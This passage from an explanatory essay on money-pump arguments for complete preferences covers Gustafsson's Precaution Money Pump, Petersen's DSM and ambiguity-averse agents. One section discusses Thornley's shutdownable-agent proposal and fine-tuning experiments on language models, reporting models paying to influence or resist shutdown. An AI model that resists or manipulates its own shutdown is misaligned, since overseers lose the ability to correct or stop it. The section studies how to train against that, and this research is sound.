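Thornley objects that the argument considers only agents that use the veto. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that both offers are coming never keeps mushroom, because it can see that two trades lead to pepperoni. It therefore has no chance of ending up with mushroom, and the contract can't shift any probability from mushroom to pepperoni. The agent's preferences still have gaps, so if someone offers it only anchovy and pepperoni, it may take either.

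An agent that does not foresee the second offer may keep mushroom and miss the pepperoni. But Thornley points out that it will not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. That leaves the far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent, who gains by filling a gap only if some money pumps are more likely than others. Suppose the agent will face one of two problems with equal probability. In one, choosing A means missing A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

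0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first problem has a probability of 0.6, a designer who makes the agent always choose B can reduce the figure to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and then it can use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth replies that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they do not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the anchovy as a gamble. If there is a 1/2 probability that someone later offers pepperoni, and the agent would accept it with probability p, taking the anchovy gives a p/2 chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise leaves the agent with anchovy. The agent compares this gamble with keeping mushroom, and if it has no preference between them, it may choose either.

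Another reader objected that keeping mushroom never turns out better by the agent's own ranking and sometimes turns out worse. Thornley replied that a small chance of an improvement doesn't have to create a preference. Suppose someone scores careers for love and money, and the weight on love can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. An accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accountant scores 0 and 11, and a musician scores 10 and 0.

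| Option | Love | Money | Value if love has weight 0.4 | Value if love has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant for certain | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Musician (90%) or better-paid accountant (10%) | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The gamble always yields a career that is either better than the first or incomparable with it, yet the person has no preference between the two rows. Thornley adds that the reader's principle would lead to cyclic preferences. Under this principle, a gamble is better than an alternative if it sometimes yields something better than the alternative and otherwise yields something incomparable with it. Let A− and B− be soured versions of A and B. Then B is better than a coin toss between B− and A+, and that toss is better than A. But A is better than a toss between A− and B+, and that toss is better than B.

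These replies show that a far-sighted agent can avoid the losses without the contract, but not that it would refuse to sign. Wentworth notes that in Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent between keeping a gap and filling it, and Thornley accepts this as an unsolved problem. If an agent with a gap between x and y comes to prefer x, it will later choose x over y. That choice does not conflict with its present preferences, so they give it no reason to keep the gap.

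Wentworth also suggests that the Caprice Rule fills the gaps in the agent's preferences anyway, only more slowly, because each choice between incomparable options adds a preference. Thornley agrees that the constraints from these choices accumulate, but says that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options. That might take a very long time or never happen.

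### Permitted, required and chosen

Petersen denies that choices made under DSM add preferences when the agent knows its decision tree. The argument uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent actually makes. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we learn only what it chose, because its preferences also permitted it to go to the water.

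Similarly, when the agent in the urn chain refuses 15 on green, it is only carrying out the plan it chose. That bet was never a permissible aim, so refusing it doesn't remove any option that was permissible at the start.

Comparing the agent's choices across different menus shows how its preferences differ from complete ones. Let A be 15 on green, A+ be 18 on green, B be 15 on red and B+ be 18 on red. Each bet on green is incomparable with each bet on red.

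| Menu | What the agent may choose | What a complete ordering with A+ and B tied predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ only |

A complete ordering that permits both A+ and B from the first menu must rank them equally. Since B+ is better than B, the ordering must also rank B+ above A+. An agent following this ordering would therefore always take B+ from the second menu, but the agent with imprecise probabilities may take A+.

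A single series of choices can show the same thing. Suppose the agent first takes A or B+, then takes A+ or B, and keeps both bets. The possible pairs have these values:

| Pair of bets | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member |
|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 14.67 | 7.33 |
| B+ and A+ | 14 | 10 |
| B+ and B | 11 | 11 |
| A and B | 11.67 | 8.33 |

DSM excludes only the last pair, which is worse than the second under both members. An expected-utility maximiser could permit the other three only if they tied, but no weighting of the two members makes all three tie.

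An observer who sees only one series of choices can still find a complete ordering that fits it. Thornley suggested a counterexample, in which an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. The first two trades seem to show a tie between A and B, which the improvement in B+ should have broken. A reader replied that an agent that liked A best might have planned to trade A away and then get it back. The reader is right that one history can't rule out a complete ordering, but the menus show that no single complete ordering captures everything the agent is disposed to do.

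### When a new option appears

Petersen's argument about permissible plans does not cover an agent that thinks it has reached the end of its decision tree and then receives an offer it had never considered. For such cases, Petersen extends DSM by joining the old tree to the new one. The agent compares its present options with everything in the combined tree, so it still avoids anything worse than an option it knowingly gave up.

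Whether a gap closes depends on whether the surprise adds a new prospect, meaning a new final outcome. If it does not, the agent's choice between options that were permissible at the start remains open (Proposition 7). Suppose the agent knew about three bets, 18 on green, 15 on red and 15 on green, and took the bet on red. Someone then unexpectedly lets it swap for 18 on green. It may accept or refuse, because both bets were permissible among the original three, and removing options cannot make either impermissible.

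In Example 6 of the article, a gap does close. Suppose the agent knew of only two bets, 18 on green and 15 on red, when it took the bet on red. It then receives an unexpected offer of 15 on green. That bet is incomparable with the one it holds but worse than the one it gave up, so the extended rule makes it keep red. The agent had no plan that ruled out 15 on green, because it had never considered that bet. Keeping both options open would let the agent complete the money pump, so the rule can protect the agent here only by closing the gap.

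Propositions 8 and 9 limit how far this can go when the agent's preferences are transitive and no chance events occur. Under Proposition 8, if the available options are incomparable with one another and the agent prefers no other prospect to any of them, the choice stays open whatever new options appear.

Proposition 9 adds the assumption that comparability is transitive. All prospects then fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two prospects in the same class but no two in different classes. The best prospects in each class are safe from trammelling, so the agent may always choose freely among at least as many prospects as there are classes. If the only prospects are the four bets above, there is one class for green and one for red. The agent may always choose freely between 18 on green and 18 on red, but it can lose that freedom between 15 on green and 15 on red.

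These guarantees are weak for an ordinary credal set. The agent cannot compare a bet that pays 18 on green with one that pays 15 on red, but prefers a sure payment of 10 to either bet. Comparability is therefore not transitive once such payments are possible, and Proposition 9 does not apply. Proposition 8 does not help either if there is always a larger prize that the agent would prefer. The results are more useful when something other than the size of the prize separates the classes. Petersen's example is a set of prospects that each have a label and an amount, where the agent prefers larger amounts but cannot compare prospects with different labels.

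### A gap between earlier and later shutdown

In Thornley's proposal for artificial agents, the label is the time of shutdown. An agent with complete preferences either prefers early or late shutdown or is exactly indifferent between them. If it has a preference, it has a reason to prevent shutdown or to bring it about. If it is indifferent, the slightest change in either prospect would give it a preference, whereas a preferential gap can survive small changes.

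Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent might prefer to earn more money before a given shutdown time, but would have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, argue that it would plausibly not spend resources to make one length more likely than another, and so would not spend them to resist shutdown. This protection may not last if agents with gaps in their preferences tend to fill them, which is why Wentworth and Lorell considered their argument bad news for the proposal.

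Early experiments have trained agents to behave in this way. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. For Qwen, the average probability of doing so roughly halved, from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. In another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which covers four language models, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained with a conventional reward. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that in a simple game where an agent can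 collect more coins by lasting longer, a neutral agent still chooses the shorter game half the time.

Wentworth argues that Petersen's distinction between required and chosen options does not matter for this purpose. Under DSM, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If its plan requires that nobody press the shutdown button, it may stop people from pressing it, even if a plan in which they did press it was equally permissible. On this view, trammelling still occurs under DSM, and all of it happens at the first step.

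Petersen agrees that DSM alone would not make an agent safe to shut down. The agent needs several permissible plans so that it has no reason to shift probability between them. The further conditions in Thornley's proposal have to ensure that the agent leaves the shutdown button alone.

Wentworth then restated the requirement in terms of behaviour, saying that the agent should turn down costly opportunities to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, while still pursuing better results in either case. Another participant doubted that a far-sighted agent could do this. Suppose it has A, in which the button is unpressed, and can trade A for B, in which the button is pressed, and then B for A+. The agent gives up a sure improvement if it keeps A, but affects whether the button is pressed if it trades. Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end with either A+ or B, and that it has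 no reason to favour either. The critic pointed out that DSM still forces it to leave A.

Petersen's reply shows that the gap between A+ and B remains, but the critic is right that this gap does not stop the agent from pressing the button on its way to A+. Petersen had not yet formally described an agent that satisfies both DSM and Thornley's other conditions at the time of the exchange, so it was still an open question whether those conditions would prevent such an agent from manipulating the button without making it pass up improvements.

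## Can incomplete preferences survive if only the remaining options count?

Under DSM, an agent can keep its incomplete preferences because bets it gave up earlier still affect what it may choose now. Separability requires that choices depend only on the remaining options. Gustafsson argues that if separability holds, a trader can force an agent with incomplete preferences to pay for something it could have kept for free, and that rationality therefore requires complete preferences.

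This requirement is less demanding than it may sound, because Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when one compares them. An agent need not have a ranking of every pair of options in its head, just as a calculator can work out sums without storing them all. An agent that has not yet compared two bets therefore has a gap between them only if it would still rank neither at least as high as the other after comparing them.

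The argument also requires that gaps make a practical difference. Relabelling every tie in a complete ordering as a gap would not make the agent easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore counts something as a gap only if it survives a small souring of at least one of the options, and assumes that it then survives a small souring of the other too. The gap between 18 on green and 15 on red survives a small souring of either bet. The assumption sometimes fails. For example, an agent that requires a bet to be strictly better under every member has a gap between 18 on green, worth (8, 4), and a sure payment of 4. This gap survives a cut in the prize on green, but any cut in the sure payment makes the green bet better under both members. Such exceptions do little to protect the agent, because the trader can exploit its other gaps.

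### The principle of precaution

The single-souring pump does not force a loss, because an agent that foresees it can keep 18 on green. Gustafsson makes this caution a requirement, which the book calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, and then builds an argument on it. The requirement applies when an agent knows that it can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. If the agent prefers X to the soured version, and does not prefer Y to the soured version, it must take X. In the urn chain, X is 18 on green, the soured version is 15 on green, and Y is 15 on red.

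The principle follows from four premises:

- **The irrationality of single sourings.** An agent that knows what choices it faces is irrational if it passes up 18 on green and then takes 15 on green.
- **Rational decomposition.** If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.
- **Separability.** Only the options still open affect what it is rational to choose.
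- **Future-choice independence.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

Together, the first three premises imply that an agent that makes both swaps went wrong at the first, because separability implies that the second is permissible. Future-choice independence then implies that an agent that stops at 15 on red also went wrong, since it had the same beliefs and preferences when it gave up 18 on green as the agent that makes both swaps.

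Gustafsson also asks which swap an agent holding 15 on green would regret. When it took that bet, it turned down only 15 on red, which it does not prefer to 15 on green. It has more reason to regret the earlier swap, in which it gave up 18 on green.

One could instead use forward induction to argue that the agent's mistake is the swap to 15 on green. Forward induction means deliberating on the assumption that one's past choices were rational. Giving up 18 on green makes sense only as a way of getting 15 on red, so the agent should keep the bet on red. Gustafsson replies that once 18 on green is gone, the agent has no reason to care whether giving it up was rational.

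On another view, whether the agent's earlier choice was rational depends on what it chooses later. Gustafsson took this view in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). Giving up 18 on green would be irrational if the agent later took 15 on green, but permissible if it stopped at red. The 2022 book rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that have not happened yet.

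### Four offers

The Precaution Money Pump uses this principle twice. An agent holds 18 on green, and a trader will make up to four offers, one after another. If the agent accepts an offer, the series ends. If it refuses all four, it keeps 18 on green. It knows all this from the start and learns nothing about the urn along the way.

| Order | Bet | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member |
|---|---|---|---|
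| Offer 1 | 17 on green | 7.56 | 3.78 |
| Offer 2 | 16 on green | 7.11 | 3.56 |
| Offer 3 | 15 on red | 5 | 5 |
| Offer 4 | 14 on red | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Refuse all | 18 on green | 8 | 4 |

The agent works backwards from the end:

1. When the trader offers 14 on red, the agent can accept or keep 18 on green. The two are incomparable, so neither choice is irrational.
2. When the trader offers 15 on red, refusing could leave the agent with 14 on red, which is worse. It could also leave the agent with 18 on green, but the agent does not prefer that to either bet on red. By the principle of precaution, it must accept 15 on red.
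3. When the trader offers 16 on green, the agent knows that refusing will lead it to 15 on red. Those two bets are incomparable, so it may accept or refuse.
4. When the trader offers 17 on green, refusing could leave the agent with 16 on green, which is worse, or with 15 on red, which it does not prefer. By the principle of precaution, it must accept 17 on green.

The agent therefore swaps 18 on green for 17 on green at the first opportunity and gets nothing in return, although it could have kept its original bet by refusing every offer. Unlike the single-souring pump, this one is forcing. If small losses of money don't change the agent's preferences, the trader can line up many rounds of the scheme and ask for a large payment at the start to cancel them all. Gustafsson argues that the agent would have to pay.

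Like Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump for cyclic preferences, this pump does not assume that an agent would stay rational after an irrational choice. Gustafsson assumes only that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting itself, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. If it could reach the offer of 14 on red without choosing irrationally, the reasoning above would apply in full, and refusing 15 on red would have been irrational, which is a contradiction. If it could get only as far as the offer of 15 on red, it would accept that bet, and so might have accepted 16 on green earlier, which makes it irrational to refuse 17 on green. If it could get only as far as the offer of 16 on green, it would have to accept, and it should have taken 17 on green instead because that is better. In every case, it is irrational to refuse the first offer.

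In the last step of the argument, Gustafsson concludes that the agent's preferences are irrational. It seems irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, and the agent in this example reasoned correctly from the preferences it had. Gustafsson's newer paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2025.

### What if the agent trusts itself?

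Precaution seems even odder here than in the single-souring pump if the agent is certain of its later choices. Suppose it is sure that it will refuse all four offers. It expects to keep 18 on green if it refuses 17 on green, and 18 is better under both members of its credal set, yet the principle requires it to accept 17. Gustafsson answers that the four premises don't depend on how confident the agent is, so they are as plausible for this agent as for any other. On this account, an agent that is sure it will refuse every offer is sure it will act irrationally, since it expects to turn down 15 on red.

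Even an agent that does not know what it will do could estimate how likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose it refuses 15 on red and thinks that it will keep 18 on green with probability q and otherwise take 14 on red. Refusing is then worth

- 4.67 + 3.33q under the green-heavy member, and
- 4.67 − 0.67q under the blue-heavy member.

Accepting 15 on red is worth 5 under both the green-heavy and the blue-heavy member. If q is greater than 1/10, refusing is better under the green-heavy member and worse under the blue-heavy one, so the two choices are incomparable. The principle of precaution still requires the agent to accept, even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with 14 on red. The same problem arises with the offer of 17 on green. If refusing gives the agent more than about a 15 per cent chance of ending up with 15 on red rather than 16 on green, it is incomparable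 with accepting.

This objection relies on the defining feature of a gap, which is that a small disadvantage on one side need not settle the choice. If 18 on green and 15 on red were equally good, a small risk of getting 14 on red would be a good reason to take 15 on red at once, but they are incomparable. Gustafsson defends a more general form of precaution on the grounds that refusing 15 on red has a possible downside and no possible upside. But the agent finds 18 on green and 15 on red incomparable, and under one of the agent's probability functions, 18 on green is a considerable upside.

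The derivation from the four premises does not depend on this reasoning about upsides, so a critic still has to reject one of the premises. Treating later choices as gambles also protects the agent only partly. The trader can no longer force the agent to accept 17 on green, but the agent may still turn down 15 on red and then take 14 on red. To prevent that, it needs a rule that binds it when the last offer comes.

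### Is a forgone bet a sunk cost?

Most of the rules that would bind the agent depend on which options it has turned down. The LessWrong essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability leaves the agent without a memory. Using an example of cyclic preferences among pizza toppings, it asks why the agent cannot look at the whole decision tree, pick a final outcome in which nobody has exploited it, and stick to the plan that leads there. One reader replied that adding memory does not settle whether we should model an agent that is trying to achieve something as having a preference ordering. Another agreed that it is unrealistic to assume the agent has no memory, but thought that expected utility theory remains standard because no one has devised a more complex alternative that everyone accepts.

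Separability allows an agent to use what it remembers as evidence and to care about its past. For example, a person who has promised to sell a ticket to a friend can count keeping the promise as part of the outcome. Gustafsson denies only that parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach make a difference by themselves.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that money-pump arguments for completeness assume, probably falsely, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not adopt a policy like the Caprice Rule. Thornley is predicting how such agents will behave, whereas Gustafsson is making a claim about what rationality requires. Thornley could therefore be right that agents with incomplete preferences will avoid losses, even if breaking the policy would not be irrational for them.

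Gustafsson compares such policies to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which someone lets a cost they cannot recover affect what they do next. An agent that gave up 18 on green and must now choose between 15 on red and 15 on green cannot get its original bet back, so losing that bet is a sunk cost. Machina tried to defend sensitivity to the past against this charge. Gustafsson replies that Machina shows only that earlier choices can affect how much the agent values its present options, not that their value can depend on options the agent could have chosen but didn't. For instance, the mother in Machina's example wants the winner to have the treat because the toss made that fair.

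The sunk-cost objection has less force against an agent with gaps in its preferences than against someone who stays to the end of a bad play because the ticket was expensive. The theatregoer would rather leave, so staying goes against their present preference. The agent that keeps 15 on red does not prefer 15 on green. It uses its memory of a lost option to settle a choice that its preferences leave open, and it gives up nothing it prefers. Any way of picking between incomparable bets would be arbitrary, including this one. But the agent cannot easily explain why picking the other bet would be irrational, and Gustafsson's argument depends on this point.

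### Can a plan give the agent a reason?

Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of resolute choice and objects to each.

Under the boldest version, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson associates this version with the philosopher David Gauthier, who offers the instrumental reason that following the plan is better than what the agent could have expected if it had never adopted one. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt a plan, but says it no longer applies when the agent has to carry the plan out, because the alternative then is to abandon the plan, which the agent prefers.

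McClennen suggested that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it wants to carry out each step. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid being exploited, something seems to have been wrong with the originals. The four-offer problem also does not include the option of revising preferences. If we added it, the trader could make it expensive enough that the agent would not want to use it.

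The same reply applies to a version in which adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. An agent that plans to refuse every offer can normally still accept one. An agent that can bind itself to a plan, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, has an additional option and so faces a different decision problem.

McClennen later proposed that the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which can override its ordinary preferences. Gustafsson objects that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's preferences all things considered, which already include any wish to be steadfast. The proposal then amounts to having the agent describe outcomes more finely, an approach Gustafsson finds in both Machina and McClennen. The agent might distinguish "15 on green" from "15 on green when I could have had 18", and prefer 15 on red to the latter.

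If there were no limit on such distinctions, an agent could explain away any apparent irrationality. The academic who pays the dean for a series of swaps that ends with the original contract could say that each contract became a different outcome once they had turned another one down. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. This test allows distinctions based on fairness but, in Gustafsson's view, not ones based on having been money-pumped, because the agent has no reason to care about that for its own sake once the money is gone. This is a substantive claim about what it is rational to want, and someone who thinks that decision theory should not restrict an agent's aims can reject it.

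None of these versions fits an agent with gaps especially well, because it does not need to override its preferences or acquire new ones. A more modest version, which Gustafsson attributes to Rabinowicz, is that the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This would not help an agent with cyclic preferences, but if rationality required it, it would block the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that planned to keep 18 on green would have to refuse 14 on red at the end. It could therefore safely refuse 15 on red, and would have no reason to accept 17 on green as protection.

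Gustafsson replies that breaking the plan at the last offer would not be irrational. When the agent made its plan, its only reason to rule out ending with 14 on red was that it could have 15 on red instead. Once it has refused 15 on red, that reason no longer applies. Its original plan was never better than getting 14 on red, so it is hard to see what could be wrong with taking that bet now.

A defender can answer that the reason comes from the plan as a whole. An agent that treats its plans as binding can turn down 15 on red and be sure of keeping 18 on green, while one that reconsiders at each offer risks ending up with 14 on red. Gustafsson replied to Gauthier that such advantages are in the past by the time the agent has to act. That reply is weaker here, because keeping to the plan doesn't require the agent to do anything it disprefers. But the defender still lacks an explanation of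 why the agent would be irrational to change its mind.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions locally rather than globally. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally expect to follow its plans. Such an agent, like the one that trusts itself, will refuse all four offers and keep 18 on green, and Gustafsson has to say that its first refusal was irrational.

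### Which premise does each procedure reject?

The procedures described so far lead to different results when the trader makes the four offers:

| Procedure | Possible results | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution with backward induction | 17 on green | Nothing |
| Adopting one member | 18 on green or 15 on red, depending on the member | Nothing, because its preferences become complete |
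| Worst-case rule, with or without a virtual interval | 15 on red | Nothing in this case, because its preferences are complete |
| One coin toss between plans | 18 on green or 15 on red | Separability |
| Resolute choice | 18 on green or 15 on red | Separability |
| DSM | 18 on green or 15 on red | Separability |
| Caprice Rule, applied to whole plans | 18 on green or 15 on red | Separability |
| Forward Looking | 15 on red | Backward induction |

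Agents that adopt one probability function from their set or use the worst-case rule can rank every pair of bets, so the argument does not apply to them. Elga and Gustafsson note that ambiguity-sensitive agents with complete preferences are immune to the money pumps Gustafsson designed for agents with preferential gaps. The virtual interval violates separability when the agent learns something partway through, but the agent learns nothing in this case.

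DSM and the Caprice Rule conflict with separability when the agent is offered 14 on red. They forbid accepting this offer only because the agent has turned down 15 on red. The coin toss also conflicts with separability if the agent treats the result as binding.

Rabinowicz's view that rationality is local suggests that we could instead reject rational decomposition. Turning down 15 on red and taking 14 on red would then each be permissible, although doing both would be irrational. This keeps separability and blocks the derivation of the principle of precaution, but it leaves the agent without guidance on how to avoid doing both.

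Sud's Forward Looking rule escapes the pump without violating separability. Like Gustafsson's cautious agent, an agent using this rule accepts 15 on red if it gets that far, because refusing could lead to 14 on red. When the trader offers 16 on green, Gustafsson's agent compares that bet only with 15 on red, which it expects to get if it refuses. An agent using Forward Looking compares the bet with every series of choices still open, including the one that ends with 18 on green. Since 18 on green is better than 16 under both members, the agent must refuse. It refuses 17 on green for the same reason and ends up with 15 on red, without acting against any of its preferences.

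Gustafsson could object that an agent has no reason to reject 16 on green because of 18 on green if it knows that it will never rationally reach 18 on green. When discussing cyclic preferences, he says that an agent should treat the loss of such an option as a sunk cost even before losing it. But the agent with gaps clearly benefits from ruling out 16 on green, because it can then be sure that refusing 17 on green will lead to 15 on red, and it has nothing to take precautions against. The rule still fails in the example of the two doors, where only remembering the door it passed up would protect the agent.

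## Can an ambiguity-averse agent with complete preferences avoid money pumps?

An agent that follows the worst-case rule has no preferential gaps, so Gustafsson's pumps for agents with gaps do not work against it. But Elga and Gustafsson, in an article dated January 2026 and forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argue that under very general conditions, an agent with complete preferences that prefers known chances to unknown ones will pay for something it could have kept for free. Ellsberg had denied that ambiguity aversion amounts to "throwing away utility" in this way.

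One of their examples is a patient who must choose between three medical procedures. The first has a known success rate of 50 per cent. The other two are new, and nobody knows how likely either is to succeed, but exactly one of them would. An ambiguity-averse patient prefers the first to each of the new ones.

Suppose an agent's credal set has two members. Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a proposition, independent of the coin, that has probability 0.6 under the first member and 0.4 under the second. Each bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. A bet on or against H is worth 0.5 under both members. A bet on U is worth 0.6 under the first member and 0.4 under the second, and a bet against U is worth 0.4 under the first and 0.6 under the second, so each is worth 0.4 at worst. An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore prefers betting on H to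 betting on U, and betting against H to betting against U.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument relies only on this pair of preferences. It does not require the agent to follow the worst-case rule, or even to have a credal set. If H is the more ambiguous of the two propositions, the same argument applies to an agent that seeks ambiguity.

### How news can reverse a preference

The first of the argument's two steps shows that the agent must expect a preference reversal. The agent prefers X to Y now but knows that it will rank Y at least as high as X whether it learns that E is true or that E is false.

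Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both now and after it learns something, and that it does not change its mind about how much it wants each outcome. The agent knows all this and knows what choices it faces. Their most important assumption is Learning Elimination: once the agent has learned E, its preference between two options depends only on what they pay in states compatible with E. Suppose two lottery tickets pay according to a number drawn from 1 to 500, and someone learns that the number is either 5 or 18. To compare the tickets, they need to look only at what each pays on 5 and on 18. (The assumption does not apply to an E that the agent already treats as negligible.)

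Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on H pays exactly when a bet on U does, and likewise for bets against them. If they don't match, a bet on either one pays exactly when a bet against the other does.

Consider how the agent would rank "against H" and "against U" if it learned that H and U do not match. There are two possibilities:

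- **It prefers "against H".** In this case, "against H" is equivalent to "on U", and "against U" is equivalent to "on H". The agent therefore prefers "on U" to "on H". If H and U match, these two bets are equivalent, so it is indifferent. Whatever it learns, it will no longer prefer "on H" to "on U", as it does now.
- **It ranks "against U" at least as high.** If H and U match, "against U" and "against H" are equivalent, so the agent is indifferent. Whatever it learns, it will no longer prefer "against H" to "against U", as it does now.

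The agent's preferences are complete, so one of these must hold, and the agent cannot avoid a reversal. The proof does not assume the sure-thing principle, which many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject. A variant of the proof covers agents that are indifferent between "on H" and "on U" and have only the other preference. It also assumes that making an option worse in every state of some non-negligible set makes it worse overall.

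The worst-case rule produces a reversal of this kind when the agent updates every member:

| Bet | Before the news | If H and U match | If they do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| On H | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Against H | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| On U | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Against U | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.60) |

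The agent knows that the probability of heads is 0.5, but after either piece of news, the probability functions in its set assign different probabilities to heads. Statisticians call this dilation. The news ties the coin to U, so the agent's uncertainty about U now affects its bets on the coin. Before the news, a bet on H was worth 0.10 more than a bet against U, but afterward both have a worst-case expected value of 0.40.

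### How a reversal leads to a loss

For the second step, Elga and Gustafsson assume that an agent prefers any option to a soured version of it. They also assume that an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers some slightly soured version of X to Y, which excludes agents that favour known chances only to break ties. They do not count such agents as ambiguity-averse.

Suppose the agent holds a bet on H for which it owes a fee of 0.02, so its position is worth 0.48. It can pay another 0.02 to stop there. If it doesn't pay, it learns whether H and U match, and may then swap its position for a bet against U with no fee.

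1. If H and U match, its position is worth (0.58, 0.38) and the bet against U is worth (0.40, 0.60). The bet against U has the better worst case, so the agent swaps.
2. If they do not match, its position is worth (0.38, 0.58), and the bet against U is better under both members. The agent swaps again.
3. The agent foresees that it will end up with the bet against U whatever it learns. That bet is now worth 0.40 at worst, whereas paying another 0.02 leaves it with 0.46. The agent therefore pays.

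It could have kept 0.48 by refusing every offer. Whatever happens, this would have left it 0.02 better off than paying does.

This version of the pump works on a sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices. A different version works on a naive agent, which does not ask whether it will keep to its plan. Suppose it starts with a bet against U plus a bonus of 0.01, together worth 0.41 at worst. It accepts an offer to exchange these for the bet on H with a fee of 0.02, because it plans to keep that position at least when H and U match. After the news, it swaps the position for a bet against U without the bonus, so it ends with its original bet but 0.01 poorer. A myopic agent loses in the same way.

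Like the Precaution Money Pump, this argument does not require the assumption that an agent would stay rational after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a money pump alone does not prove irrationality. One would also have to show that suitable agents without ambiguity aversion are safe from money pumps, and answer general objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

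### How the virtual interval escapes

An agent with a virtual interval, which is a correction carried forward from earlier bets, does not pay. Before the news, its position was worth 0.48 under both members, so it had no exposure to ambiguity, and the correction keeps that exposure at zero after the news.

| News | Correction | Keep the bet on H | Swap for the bet against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and U match | (−0.10, +0.10) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.30, 0.70) |
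| They do not match | (+0.10, −0.10) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The agent keeps its bet if H and U match and swaps if they do not. When they do not match, the two bets pay in the same cases, so swapping only removes the fee. The agent therefore has a bet on the coin and pays the fee only half the time. Before the news, this plan is worth 0.49 under both members. The agent gains 0.01 by hearing the news, whereas the agent without a memory gives up 0.02 to avoid it.

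Two agents that use the method can show how this conflicts with Learning Elimination. One holds a bet on H and the other a bet on U. They learn that H and U match, so their bets now pay in the same cases. Someone offers each agent a bet against U, plus a bonus of 0.01, in exchange for its present bet. The agent with the bet on U has no correction, because the news did not change the value of its bet. It accepts, since its worst case rises from 0.40 to 0.41. The other agent counts its present bet as 0.50 and the new one as (0.31, 0.71), so it refuses. The agents have the same information and the same options, but they choose differently because their old bets would have paid in different cases if H and U had not matched.

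Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, help identify what is missing. They call updating "fact-based" if the agent compares options without considering their payoffs in states it has ruled out, and if its preferences depend only on what it has learned, not on its earlier plans or on which options it used to have. Formally, fact-based updating is almost the same as Learning Elimination.

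The virtual interval satisfies the condition about ruled-out payoffs, at least for the options on offer, because the agent values each option by its payoffs in the remaining states and adds the same correction to all of them. But the correction comes from the agent's earlier position, so the agent's preferences do not depend only on what it has learned. The lottery example supports ignoring what a ticket would have paid on other numbers. The argument also needs the claim that the holder's earlier tickets cannot matter, and the example gives less support to that.

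An agent with a virtual interval can still have a reversal. While it holds the bet on H, it ranks "against H" above "against U", but whatever it learns, it will then rank "against U" at least as high. To exploit this, a trader would have to get the agent to hold the bet against H. The agent's correction after each piece of news would then be reversed, and it would keep that bet when H and U did not match.

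Other ways out do not need a memory. An agent can adopt one member, which gives up ambiguity aversion altogether. Or it can enlarge its credal set until the set is rectangular for this news. The probability of heads would then range from 0.4 to 0.6, although the agent knows that the coin is fair. The bet on H would be worth only 0.40 at worst, the same as a bet on U, so the agent would no longer prefer it. The next table gives the value of each agent's choices under the two original members:

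| Agent | What it does | Value |
|---|---|---|
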